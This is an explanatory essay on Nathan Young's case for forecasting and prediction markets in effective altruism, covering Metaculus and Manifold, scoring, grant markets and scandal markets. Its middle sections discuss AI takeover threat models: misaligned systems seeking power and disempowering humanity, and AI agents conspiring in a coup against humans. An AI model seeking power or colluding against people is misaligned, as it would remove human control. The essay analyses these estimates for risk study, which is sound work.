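# Nathan Young's case for forecasting and prediction markets in effective altruism

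## Who Nathan Young is, and what Metaculus and Manifold do

Nathan Young is a forecaster who builds forecasting tools. He writes on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with the resources available. Since about 2020 he has argued there that effective altruists and people working on the risks of artificial intelligence should state their beliefs as probabilities, check those probabilities against events, and look at prediction markets before making decisions. These practices fall under judgmental forecasting, in which people use their own judgment to give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known.

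The two websites that matter most to Young's case are Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates into one number. Manifold is a prediction market, where users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. Its users bet a play-money currency called mana instead of cash. Young has moderated questions on Metaculus and opened many markets on Manifold.

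### From question writer to tool builder

Young took up forecasting after reading Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, a book about people who predict world events unusually well, according to the notes to the Futurati Podcast's *Nathan Young on forecasting, prediction markets, and designing good policy* (2021). He later found prediction markets, which he valued partly as a way to correct his own biases. By the end of 2021 he was a Metaculus moderator and had a newsletter, the UK Policy Forecast.

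That December, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave him $5,000 to keep writing Metaculus questions and to build links between forecasters and effective altruists. *Nathan Young*, an archive page that collects Alexander's remarks about him, also records that Young then won much larger grants and, with Alexander's approval, gave the small one lower priority.

The largest of these grants came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave him about $182,000 in 2022 for a site where people could write forecasting questions together. He built the site, called Doubtful, and users could post the questions they had edited there to prediction markets. In late 2023, Young wrote that Doubtful had failed because the editing was too complex and people didn't stick with it. He gave this explanation in *5 person dev team*, a public application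 for more funding on Manifund. FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022, but Young still held $45,000 of its money, and he listed among the risks to his project that the US government might claw the grant back and bankrupt him.

In the same application, Young wrote that forecasting wasn't very useful to decision makers, because forecasters picked the wrong outcomes and ignored the inputs that a decision maker could change. His solution was to build more tools. Estimaker, which FTX money also paid for, let a user break a problem into a tree of steps with a probability on each, and had had 70 users. Viewpoints, at viewpoints.xyz, polls large groups on their opinions. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had put $110,000 into it. Young acknowledged that forecasting and polling might both be dead ends. One commenter, Saul Munn, liked the projects but had signed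 up for Estimaker and couldn't work out how to use it, which sounds a lot like the problem with Doubtful.

Young has also forecast for the Swift Centre, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts by experts and finance professionals. The centre had received $2 million from the Future Fund by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* page. His later projects include a bird flu dashboard and, by January 2026, a dashboard of forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. He is also behind "scandal markets", which are prediction markets on whether a named person will turn out to have done something seriously wrong.

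### Calibration, the Brier score and resolution criteria

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about seven in ten of the events they gave a 70% chance happened. A well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

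The Brier score measures some of what calibration misses. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% for every event gives a score of 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70% (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), and 0.30 by forecasting 100%. Since forecasts change while a question is open, analysts often average the score over time. If a crowd forecasts 60% for half the period and 90% for the other half, and the event happens, its average score is 0.085.

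Forecasting questions need resolution criteria, written rules that decide how a question is settled, so that everyone agrees on what happened. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" is ambiguous if it drizzles only at Heathrow, so a careful writer names the weather station, the minimum rainfall and the hours that count. Young said in his 2021 interview that prediction markets work best with unambiguous criteria, and that these are harder to write than people expect.

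Some question writers let the outcome depend on someone's judgment. If no clear result arrived in time, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would settle at the probability its creator gave to an existing AI system being able to out-forecast the community, given four months of one engineer's time. Traders were therefore betting partly on the creator's future opinion. The creator promised not to trade in the market.

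### How a question runs on each site

The writer of a Metaculus question drafts its wording, the criteria for resolving it and a closing date, and moderators review the draft before the question opens. Forecasters then enter probabilities, without buying or selling anything, and revise them as news comes in. The site combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction, a weighted median in which recent forecasts count for more. With five equally weighted forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 95%, the median is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the forecaster at 95% moves to 99%. In 2017 Metaculus added a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with better track records, and on average it was more accurate than the plain median. Once the outcome is known, the site's staff resolve the question, and forecasters earn points for how accurate they were over its life. The reward is mostly reputation,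 though some tournaments offer cash prizes.

Anyone can spend some mana to open a market on Manifold about anything, including whether a date will go well. If the price is 40% and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, they can buy Yes shares, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the price is too high can buy No shares, which pushes it down. If the event happens, each Yes share pays one mana and each No share pays nothing. The market's creator decides the outcome, even if they have traded in it, though moderators can reverse a bad call. Manifold co-founder James Grugett recalled that nearly everyone thought this was crazy at first, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, but he thinks the system largely works.

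In theory, good predictors accumulate mana, and their opinions then move prices more. But users have had other ways to get rich. *Manifold markets isn't very good* (Robin, 2024) lists several: buying mana, collecting bonuses for popular questions, betting on markets about what the site's richest users would do, and running up debts on accounts they then abandoned. Grugett replied that Manifold had since cut the bonuses and stopped accounts from going negative in that way.

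Letting creators settle their own markets has its own risks. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a trader who borrowed heavily in mana, lost it betting on elections, and tried to erase the debt by falsely settling a market on the Canadian election. The transfers were soon reversed, and he ended up about five million mana in debt.

Play money probably isn't the weakest part of the design, though it may look that way. Émile Servan-Schreiber, who has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, ran an experiment more than two decades ago on whether they need real stakes and concluded that they don't (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*).

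The two formats suit different kinds of questions. Metaculus is better for public questions that many people will consult for years, which need durable wording and a forecast that no single rich user can shift. Manifold is good for questions that nobody else would bother to host. It is quick and cheap to use, and in 2024 it had more than 1,000 markets on AI safety alone. Prices in a busy market can also reflect news within minutes, while a pooled forecast may take days. Markets do badly on human extinction, since no trader can collect on a correct Yes. Robin noted that a few wealthy users had kept some of those prices where they wanted them, at a near-certain loss.

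EA organisations have mostly used Metaculus when they wanted a set of questions answered. The EA Forum's *Metaculus* page lists a 2021 nuclear risk tournament announced by Michael Aird of the research group Rethink Priorities, a 2023 tournament on Chinese AI chips for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a 2024 series with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy, the large EA funder now called Coefficient Giving, granted Metaculus $5.5 million in May 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026), and EA Funds gave over $300,000. Manifold began with a $20,000 grant from Astral Codex Ten, according to the archive page *James Grugett*. EA-aligned grants later paid for a scheme that let users turn mana into donations to charity. Whether the platforms earned this support is part of the later dispute over forecasting funding.

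### Which site forecast better

Robin's post also compared the two sites' Brier scores, a comparison that critics of Manifold have cited. Metaculus scored 0.111, by its own measurement, and Manifold scored 0.168. Robin added that Manifold's prices leaned towards Yes, meaning that its traders expected too many things to happen, but conceded that the two sites were not answering all the same questions.

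Grugett called this the crux. Manifold had over 130,000 user-made markets at every level of seriousness, and personal questions tend to score worse than scientific ones. He was right that this matters, because even a perfect forecaster's score depends on the questions. Such a forecaster would give a coin flip 50% and score 0.25, but would give one particular face of a twenty-sided die 5% and average about 0.048. If each event had a true chance of about 13% on one site and about 21% on the other, that alone could produce the whole gap between 0.111 and 0.168. The two headline figures therefore don't show which crowd was better.

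A fair comparison requires both crowds to forecast the same questions. A Metaculus employee who posts as nikos made one in March 2023, in *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*. He used 64 Metaculus questions that a bot had copied onto Manifold and that had resolved yes or no. Over the same time window for each question, Metaculus's average score was 0.084 and Manifold's was 0.107, where lower is better. Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64. The difference was statistically significant on every test he tried, but well under half the size of the gap in the headline figures.

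There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The person running the bot chose questions by personal preference, favouring EA topics and the war in Ukraine, so the outcomes were partly correlated. All the questions came from Metaculus, which had far more forecasters on them. A commenter guessed that some of the Manifold copies had fewer than ten trades. So nikos compared a large crowd with some thin markets, which shows a real difference between the sites but perhaps not between pooling forecasts and trading on them.

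Alexander's annual forecasting contest, which also sets everyone the same questions, gave mixed results. Manifold placed in the 99.5th percentile in the 2022 contest. A year later it did worse than a simple average of the same number of people, and worse than Metaculus. From all this, my best guess is that Metaculus was slightly more accurate than Manifold in 2022 and 2023 on the kind of question Metaculus usually asks.

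Later comparisons have included real-money markets. Young had wanted a public site that scored the platforms side by side, and when a programmer built one, Calibration City, Young gave it $110 over two donations. Grugett cited the site in 2024 as evidence that Manifold generally beat two of the real-money markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. A commenter on a later Manifold market read the site's chart as showing Polymarket ahead, but warned that the questions might differ. The broadest evidence is a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

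### The two platforms in 2026

Manifold tried to move beyond play money by adding sweepstakes, a legal route to cash prizes, but closed them in early 2025 because fewer people used them than it had hoped and they made the site confusing. In a letter to investors, Manifold's chief executive, Stephen Grugett, described a team of three that planned to earn money from a job board and sponsored tournaments. The site still ran on its play money, mana, in January 2026, when Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) set out new rules for borrowing it. Grugett and Ian Phillips have also founded MNX, a separate real-money exchange for AI-related assets, which raised $6.4 million, according to DigitalToday.

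In 2022, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company with public goals written into its charter. Metaculus (2022) attributed the change to its work with nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics. It now sells tournaments, private versions of the site and the services of its professional forecasters, and its autumn 2026 Cup offers $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

Metaculus's human crowd has also lost its clear lead over machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. In a separate summer contest, ten Metaculus professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a margin that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found statistically indistinguishable from zero. The professionals had led by about 20 points in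 the second quarter of 2025. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets have long covered only a small sample of general-interest questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) sees AI forecasters as a way past this limit, because they can take on questions that no crowd has gathered to answer.

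## The argument for stating probabilities, and its use on AI risk

Metaculus and Manifold produce probabilities, so their value depends on whether people are better off holding beliefs in that form. Young thinks they are, mostly because other people can check numbers. Someone who calls an event "unlikely" can always say, if it happens, that unlikely things sometimes do. If they give probabilities instead, anyone can check their calibration over many events.

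*Suggested forecasting wiki text addition* (Young, 2022) makes this case in a long entry that Young proposed for the EA Forum's wiki that December. He and a friend had written the text for the wiki of LessWrong, a related discussion site. The entry describes forecasting as a way for people and institutions to test their internal models of reality. People with good records can trust their future predictions in the same area, and organisations whose decision makers have good records can be more confident in their choices.

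The entry borrows an example from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, who asked whether Joe Biden would still be US president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which suggests a probability of about 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the five presidents who had left office by that point raises the figure to about 92%. Death rates for a man of 78 suggest 85%. Biden was still in office, so all three methods favored the correct outcome, but one event can't show which method is best. Comparing them requires many similar questions, which don't exist for some subjects.

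A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, objected to the entry's suggestion that forecasting means making statements and then scoring them, because it excludes questions such as what the world will be like in 100 years. He still voted for the text as better than nothing. His objection is a good one, and it applies to the entry's main worked example, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which nobody will score in time to learn whose judgement to trust.

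### Splitting AI risk into steps

That worked example relies on question decomposition: splitting a question into steps, giving each a probability, and combining them. Young used six figures from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole chain:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

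The steps come from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Young summarised it in *AI Probability Trees*, part of a series in which he turned experts' views on AI into diagrams. Carlsmith's own figures multiply to about 5%.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
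| There are strong incentives to build or use it | 80% | 85% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look safe | 40% | 75% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 35% |

The columns illustrate Young's claim that decomposition helps people find where they disagree. Lifland's total is 35% and Carlsmith's is 5%, and most of the gap comes from two rows: how hard it is to make AI safe, and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control. If Carlsmith used Lifland's figures for just those two steps, his total would rise to about 19%. Arguing about either step would be more useful than arguing about the totals, which don't show where the two disagree.

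Young's comments on Carlsmith were mildly optimistic. He thought people underrated competition between AI systems. He argued that butchers and bakers provide dinner even though they are selfish, and that an AI might prefer being paid to risking a trillion dollars of damage. He also described the worlds in which a step in Carlsmith's argument fails. The most likely, at 35%, is that nobody can build such AI by 2070. The second most likely, at 31%, is that safe systems are about as easy to build as unsafe ones. He called this a great world and hoped to live in it.

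The wiki entry also makes a weaker claim for decomposition, that errors in the separate estimates cancel out. This happens only if the errors are unrelated. Someone who is generally too worried about AI will probably overestimate the probability at every step, and multiplying the estimates compounds the errors. Cutting each of Lifland's six figures by a tenth lowers the total from 35% to about 19%.

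Such estimates can also be too low. Carlsmith no longer fully endorses his figures, and in 2022 he raised his total from 5% to more than 10%. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, on Astral Codex Ten, includes the suggestion that social pressure had kept the earlier total low, without any intent to deceive. Splitting a question into six parts doesn't prevent this, since a person can bias six estimates as easily as one.

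### Young's own model

Young built his own model in *AI risk/reward*, a post from about May 2023. He spent roughly two days on it and asked readers to look for errors. The model begins with the chance that by 2040 AI can do any task on a computer as well as the best humans and at least as fast, which he put at 65%.

Young saw two kinds of world that could follow if that happens. He gave a 19% probability to a world where between one and five AI agents are ten times better than every other agent and every human, and 81% to one where six or more agents share the top level. He thought AI agents would probably be averse to plans involving slavery or genocide, much as people are. He put the probability of this at 85% if there are many leading agents, but only 45% if there are few. He reasoned that language models seemed to have fairly human preferences unless someone prompted them adversarially,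 and that companies don't want products that occasionally favour genocide. A world with a few vastly superior agents seemed more alien to him, and so more likely to be ruthless.

Many agents would also have to work together against humans, which he put at 42%. Finally, he gave a 50% chance that AIs' plans would go better with humans enslaved and 10% that they would go better with humans dead, or 60% in all. Young published the full calculation as an interactive diagram. A simplified reconstruction from the figures in the post is:

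0.65 × (0.19 × 0.55 + 0.81 × 0.15 × 0.42) × 0.60 ≈ 0.06

The 0.55 and 0.15 are the chances that the agents are not averse to atrocity. The result, about 6%, does not yet account for whether AIs control enough resources or whether their coup succeeds. His median guesses for the share of world GDP that AIs would control in 2040 were 30% with few leading agents and 26% with many. He also moved his answer towards the median of superforecasters, because doing so usually improved his forecasts. His final estimate was a 3% chance that AI kills or enslaves humanity by 2050.

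About two thirds of the 6% comes from the world with few leading agents, though Young thought that world unlikely. Raising its probability from 19% to 40%, with everything else unchanged, would raise the result to about 10%. Young recognised how much depended on this. He argued that in a world of many agents, a conspiracy needs all the AIs involved to keep quiet, so a single good one could expose it. But this depends on the agents differing from one another. Young was counting agents, not models, so his "many" could include thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy is willing to join a coup, the others may well be too.

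Young's adjustment towards superforecasters' estimates is harder to defend. He didn't say which superforecasters he had in mind, but those in a 2022 tournament gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 21% chance of arriving by 2050, according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...*, an EA Forum post. In his first step, Young gave a similarly demanding kind of AI a 65% chance by 2040. People who expect AGI late will tend to expect little harm from it by 2050, so using their view of the harm while keeping his own view of the timing combines estimates that rest on different assumptions about when AGI will arrive.

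He was at least open about these adjustments. The post also covers benefits, including the chance of ending ageing by 2050. His model gave 43%, he thought superforecasters would say no more than 1%, and he settled on 13%, calling the correction his "bodge factor". This gives his model a weight of a little under 30%. A reader who trusts the model more can raise that weight and get a higher estimate.

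### P(doom), the three-year limit and the AGI dashboard

Writing the post put Young off P(doom), a person's single probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He called himself one of the worst offenders for talking about it. He wrote that people could be comparing things they might predict and usefully disagree on, but instead "we end up arguing over a made up number". He placed his own headline figures at the bottom of the post and told readers not to take them seriously. He thought it would be more productive to discuss the next three years or so, since "Forecasts outside of 3 years are terrible."

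Young had linked several nearer questions to prediction markets, including whether AI would be better than humans at science in 2025, whether a single language model would be ten times more competent than all others in 2027, and whether AI would be fully running a successful billion-dollar hedge fund in 2030 (he gave this last one 20%). Only the science question has reached its date. It was supposed to inform the 65% for superhuman AI, but Young admitted in a footnote that its box in his diagram didn't connect to anything because he hadn't known how to do it. Even a clear answer would therefore have left the model's output unchanged. He also never said how far the hedge fund result should move the 65%. A forecaster who wants to use near-term questions to revise a long-term estimate has to write down in advance how the answers would change it, for example by giving one probability for 2040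 if such a fund exists in 2030 and another if it doesn't.

Young seems to ignore the three-year limit in his later AGI timelines dashboard, published under the name Goodheart Labs. It combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026, its median date for AGI was 2031, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2043, mostly well beyond three years away.

A partial defence is that a question writer can try to define and resolve the arrival of AGI while there are still people around to learn from the result, which isn't true of extinction. The dashboard also shows a wide interval, and its early end can soon be checked. But long-range AGI forecasts have been very unstable. Over four years, the average Metaculus estimate of the wait fell from 50 years to five. Definitions matter too, as Young pointed out when he discussed Carlsmith. Metaculus's version of AGI had to pass a two-hour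 Turing test, score well on expert questions and have general robotic abilities, while Carlsmith's had to outperform the best humans at things like science and political strategy. A combined date can hide these differences. The dashboard is a good record of what forecasters currently expect, but Young's rule from 2023 is a reason not to plan around its median.

### Are invented numbers better than none?

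The dispute over rough numbers intensified after *AI 2027* attracted a large audience. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal drew six curves that each arguably fitted the data on AI progress. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman AI programmers ranged from within a year to never. A reader of titotal's Substack added that a rationalist mantra, "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics", would do more harm than good to public knowledge.

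Young quoted that remark in late 2025 and weakly disagreed. In *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, he put himself in the camp that would "make up statistics and be clear about that". A commenter called Arepo, in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, was sympathetic but worried that invented numbers steer people away from extreme probabilities and draw attention to whichever pathways are easiest to define. Arepo also worried that a bare number doesn't show how its author reached it or how confident they are. Young replied that giving numbers is better than not giving them, and that thinking carefully about them is better still. He found the worries about side effects "galaxy-brained", meaning too clever, and thought they could as easily point the other way.

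Arepo is right about extreme probabilities, and scoring does little to help. Suppose an event has a one in 100,000 chance and a forecaster says 1%, because people usually talk in percentages. The forecast is a thousand times too high, but it worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0001. If the event would kill eight billion people, the forecast implies 80 million expected deaths instead of 80,000, which could redirect a whole budget. Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve this, because "very unlikely" covers both figures and a reader can't see the mistake.

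The worry about pathways applies to Young's model. Every path to harm in it requires superhuman AI by 2040, which is assigned a 65% probability, so the model leaves out harm from weaker systems. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecasting group's post of its forecasts, made the same complaint about asking first whether AGI arrives and then whether disaster follows. To address the problem, Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his six steps, and he admitted that this was unprincipled.

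Young and Arepo agree more about hidden reasoning than their exchange suggests. Arepo likes forecasting, and ideally wants people to share beliefs as probability distributions so that others can substitute their own assumptions and rerun the calculation. Young's trees already let readers do some of this, but they don't distinguish a confident 85% from a hesitant one. Young also complained in 2023 that P(doom) leaves people arguing over a made-up number, which is close to Arepo's complaint about numbers with no visible source. "Numbers beat no numbers" is too generous to a bare P(doom), because nobody can score it in time or examine the assumptions behind it.

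Young also argued that people who make such forecasts seem better at changing their minds, probably better than the media and academics, and that the *AI 2027* team could admit to being wrong. Lifland's response to titotal supports the claim about the team. Lifland conceded several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and later added that the resulting changes might move the team's median significantly. His response is much weaker evidence that forecasters are better at changing their minds than academics, some of whom also correct their work.

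Published numbers can do damage before anyone corrects them. JWS, another commenter on titotal's critique, gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error. The researchers could find the error because the claim was numerical, but the numbers had also made the paper persuasive. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, an EA Forum post, accepts that numbers can reveal hidden assumptions but warns that putting invented numbers through a model doesn't turn them into evidence. MichaelA, in a reply to ben_chugg, listed overconfidence, anchoring on the first figure and undervaluing new information among the possible drawbacks of explicit probabilities.

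The best argument on Young's side concerns what people do when they don't state probabilities or other estimates. *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* points out that a decision maker who won't put a rough number on something unglamorous, like the suffering of animals that aren't cute, will usually treat it as worth nothing. For AI, Titotal proposed choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that this is hard without at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities are, and *The practical value of flawed models* expresses doubt that such plans exist in AI governance.

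People who are unsure of a probability can honestly give a range instead. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also commented on titotal's critique, argued that when the evidence is too ambiguous to favour one precise probability over another, people should hold a set of probabilities. If one option is better under every probability in the set, they should take it, and otherwise either choice is permissible. Ryan Greenblatt objected that any honest range would stretch nearly from 0 to 1 and so would settle nothing. DiGiovanni denied that ranges need be so wide, especially for everyday decisions. But even a narrower range can fail to settle decisions about AI risk. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of losses in a catastrophe is worth buying if the catastrophe is more than 5% likely. If the range runs from Young's 3% to Lifland's 35%, DiGiovanni's rule permits either buying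 the precaution or not. Someone with a budget still has to choose, and will probably rely on a number even if they don't write it down.

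## Markets on grants, organisations and people

Someone with a budget needs to know what their money would change, and few forecasting questions are about that. The LessWrong wiki's *Forecasting and Prediction* page notes that forecasting sites cover whether Vladimir Putin will leave power, but a policymaker would find it more useful to know how his departure in a particular six weeks would affect the risk of a rogue nuclear warhead. Even that probably isn't specific enough, because it doesn't compare policies. The page adds that decision makers mostly distrust forecasts, so they might ignore even perfect ones.

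Young probably wrote the complaint, judging by the LessWrong wiki's edit history, but it is missing from the text he took from this page for his proposed EA Forum entry.

### Pricing a grant

In a conditional market, people bet on an outcome, and the bets count only if a stated condition is met. *Quick proposal* (Young, 2023) suggested using such markets to give away money through Manifund, the funding site connected to Manifold. Manifund lets donors give budgets to "regrantors", who choose the projects, and Young imagined a regrantor that followed market prices. This would be a small version of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies based on market predictions of their results.

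For each project, traders would forecast some measure of success with and without the regrantor's grant. The regrantor would take the difference, perhaps divide it by the cost, rank the projects by the result, and fund them in order until the money ran out. Suppose a research team wants $50,000 to build a dataset, and the prices imply a 40% chance of success with the grant and 25% without it. The grant seems to add 15 percentage points, or 0.3 points per $1,000. If a $10,000 grant would raise another project's chance from 50% to 58%, it adds 0.8 points per $1,000 and should come first, provided the two successes are worth about the same.

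Young wanted to use a single market with four options to forecast the chance of success both with and without funding. If the prices are 24% for funded success, 36% for funded failure, 10% for unfunded success and 30% for unfunded failure, the chance of success with funding is 24 / (24 + 36) = 40%. Without funding it is 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%. One of the four options always pays out, whereas with two separate markets the site has to cancel every bet in the market for the choice the funder didn't make.

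Neither design guarantees that the 15-point difference is the effect of the grant. Suppose traders think the team is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong teams succeed 45% of the time and weak ones 20%, with or without the money. The funder interviews the team, judges it correctly 80% of the time, and pays if it seems strong. The chance of success is then:

With the grant: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%

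Without it: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 20% = 25%

Traders who understood all this would produce exactly the prices above, even though the $50,000 would achieve nothing. The prices differ only because the funder's decision reveals how the interview went.

Young listed this problem in his proposal and credited it to a commenter, Lizka. His example was a grant for Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, to switch to global health. Cotra would be most willing to switch if someone had already solved AI alignment, so traders might expect the grant to go well even if switching today would be a mistake.

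Lizka thought the problem was a reason to base funding decisions automatically on the prices, since the funder's private knowledge would then play no part. Another commenter pointed out that the "if funded" price would still be conditional on the final prices favouring funding, which is itself evidence that the project is good. A lottery would avoid this, because a random draw reveals nothing about the team. But if the site used a lottery to decide one application in twenty and counted only the bets on those, it would cancel 95% of bets.

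Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland explained in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) that cancelled bets discourage traders. If a trader expects to make 20% on a bet that stands only if a project is funded, and the funder accepts one application in ten, the average return is 2%. The money may also be locked up for years. Trading is therefore likely to be thin on the grants that funders know least about.

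Young also needed a measure of success, and he suggested three: the future price of "impact certificates", which let investors buy the credit for a project's results in the hope of reselling it; a score from experts or the community after five to ten years; or a vote at that point on whether the grant had been a good idea. These measures are hard to apply to projects that never go ahead, which have no results to score, and Young admitted he didn't quite understand how certificates would handle this.

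Lizka thought Young had understated the difficulty. Someone betting on a vote in five years' time would study the voters and how their biases might change, which isn't the same as studying the project. Voters might also miss some benefits, such as how much a grant helped one person build skills. Young asked whether Lizka would criticise Open Philanthropy too, since its grants often take five years or more to show results. That is a fair reply about slow feedback, but it doesn't make the vote a better measure.

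An objection from Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifold and Manifund, changed Young's mind. Chen thought a grantmaker's biggest problem was finding the few projects that are orders of magnitude more successful than the rest. A market on whether a project passes some threshold can't distinguish a modest success from an enormous one, and a percentage leaves out most of what a written progress report would include. Young added a note to his post calling it "a hammer looking for a nail". He still thought a $50,000 trial would be reasonable, with a safeguard against obviously crazy or corrupt grants.

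Interest in impact certificates has since faded. In *What happened to impact markets*, a Manifund organiser recalls proposing a session on them at a conference and getting no sign-ups, even though the speakers included several noted supporters.

### Why companies dropped their markets

Companies tried prediction markets long before Manifund existed, and the forecasts were often good. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed the record for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering a market for its staff. At Siemens, traders in an internal market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the usual planning tools suggested it could be met. A thinly traded market at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales more accurately than the company's own forecasts. A study of three firms found that the squared error of market forecasts was as much as 25% lower than that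 of expert forecasts.

Most companies stopped anyway. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with academics did, and Google's ended after its main advocates left. Google tried again in 2020. Schwartz (2024) reports in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that employees made plenty of predictions, but it was hard to turn them into anything decision makers could act on. The problem described in the wiki therefore arises even in a company that can write whatever questions it likes.

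One problem is that a market may cost more than its forecast is worth. Yagudin and colleagues imagined 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, each spending one to four hours on a market, so one forecast would cost between $1,000 and $40,000. If managers would take the same steps to rescue a late project whatever the market showed, a more accurate probability of lateness has no value to them.

Markets can also embarrass people. Hanson argued that someone who volunteers to run a hiring committee often wants to hire an ally, so they won't welcome a market predicting which candidate would be best for the company. Employees who bet that a colleague's project will fail may start hoping it does.

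The three authors disagreed about which explanation mattered most. Nuño Sempere argued that if internal markets were as good as advertised, firms like Google and Microsoft would have kept them. Companies do buy software that forecasts sales, so he blamed high costs and limited usefulness more than office politics. Misha Yagudin was less sure that companies adopt whatever works, and worried about morale. Eli Lifland couldn't tell whether firms had dropped the markets because they weren't worth it or because managers felt undermined.

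Sempere's comparison with software is suggestive, but it can't rule out the political explanation, because sales software doesn't let the whole office bet against a named manager's plan. All three advised Upstart against a company-wide market. Lifland preferred to start with the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. This also seems better suited to a small charity, since the Siemens and Hewlett-Packard markets were considered tiny with 20 to 60 traders, and many charities don't have that many staff.

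### Scandal markets after FTX

People can open a market about a public figure without a manager's permission. After FTX collapsed in November 2022 with customers' money missing, effective altruists debated on the EA Forum what they could have done differently. A comment on *How could we have avoided this* cited a Metaculus forecast from early that year, in which about 40 forecasters gave FTX a 1% chance of defaulting on customer funds. Another commenter proposed scandal markets on Manifold with anonymous trading, so that people could act on suspicions they had no incentive to voice.

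Young opened markets on whether various trusted figures were committing fraud. Scott Alexander had been wondering how he could ever trust anyone again, and he endorsed the idea in a post preserved on the archive page *Nathan Young*. Alexander said that if anyone stayed above 33%, he would either cut ties with them or publish his reasons for not doing so. According to an update to the post, some people had taken the markets too seriously, and Young had deleted them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022), Alexander wrote that "some important people freaked out" and asked Young to take the markets down.

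Alexander thought the markets would warn potential victims, who are often the last to hear what people in a "whisper network" already know. He also thought they would settle arguments after a scandal. If the price had been 1% beforehand, associates who said they couldn't have known were right, whereas a price of 66% would support the people who said there were red flags. Treating a low price as proof is too generous to the associates, because a price reflects what traders knew and were prepared to bet on. If the people with damaging information keep quiet, the price will be low, and they could then cite it in their own defence.

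The 33% threshold also has drawbacks. If prices are well calibrated, about two in three people at 33% will be innocent. You would also expect about two scandals among a hundred people at 2%, none of whom would have crossed the threshold.

Other users soon created markets to replace Young's. One was about Alexander, who welcomed the accountability, and another was on whether scandal markets would do more good than harm. Later, according to Longterm Wiki, Manifold hosted a market on whether substantial evidence would emerge by the end of 2025 that members of the FTX Future Fund team had strongly suspected fraud before FTX collapsed.

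Alexander tested how easily someone could manipulate such a market, using one about Chen, with Chen's permission. He spent about $2 worth of play money to push the price from 4% to 95%, and it was back at 4% within 40 minutes. He conceded that a real attacker might place many small bets and aim for a change of only a few points. The test also covered only an attempt to damage someone's reputation by raising the price. A fraudster would want to lower it, and few people would notice a fall from 4% to 1%.

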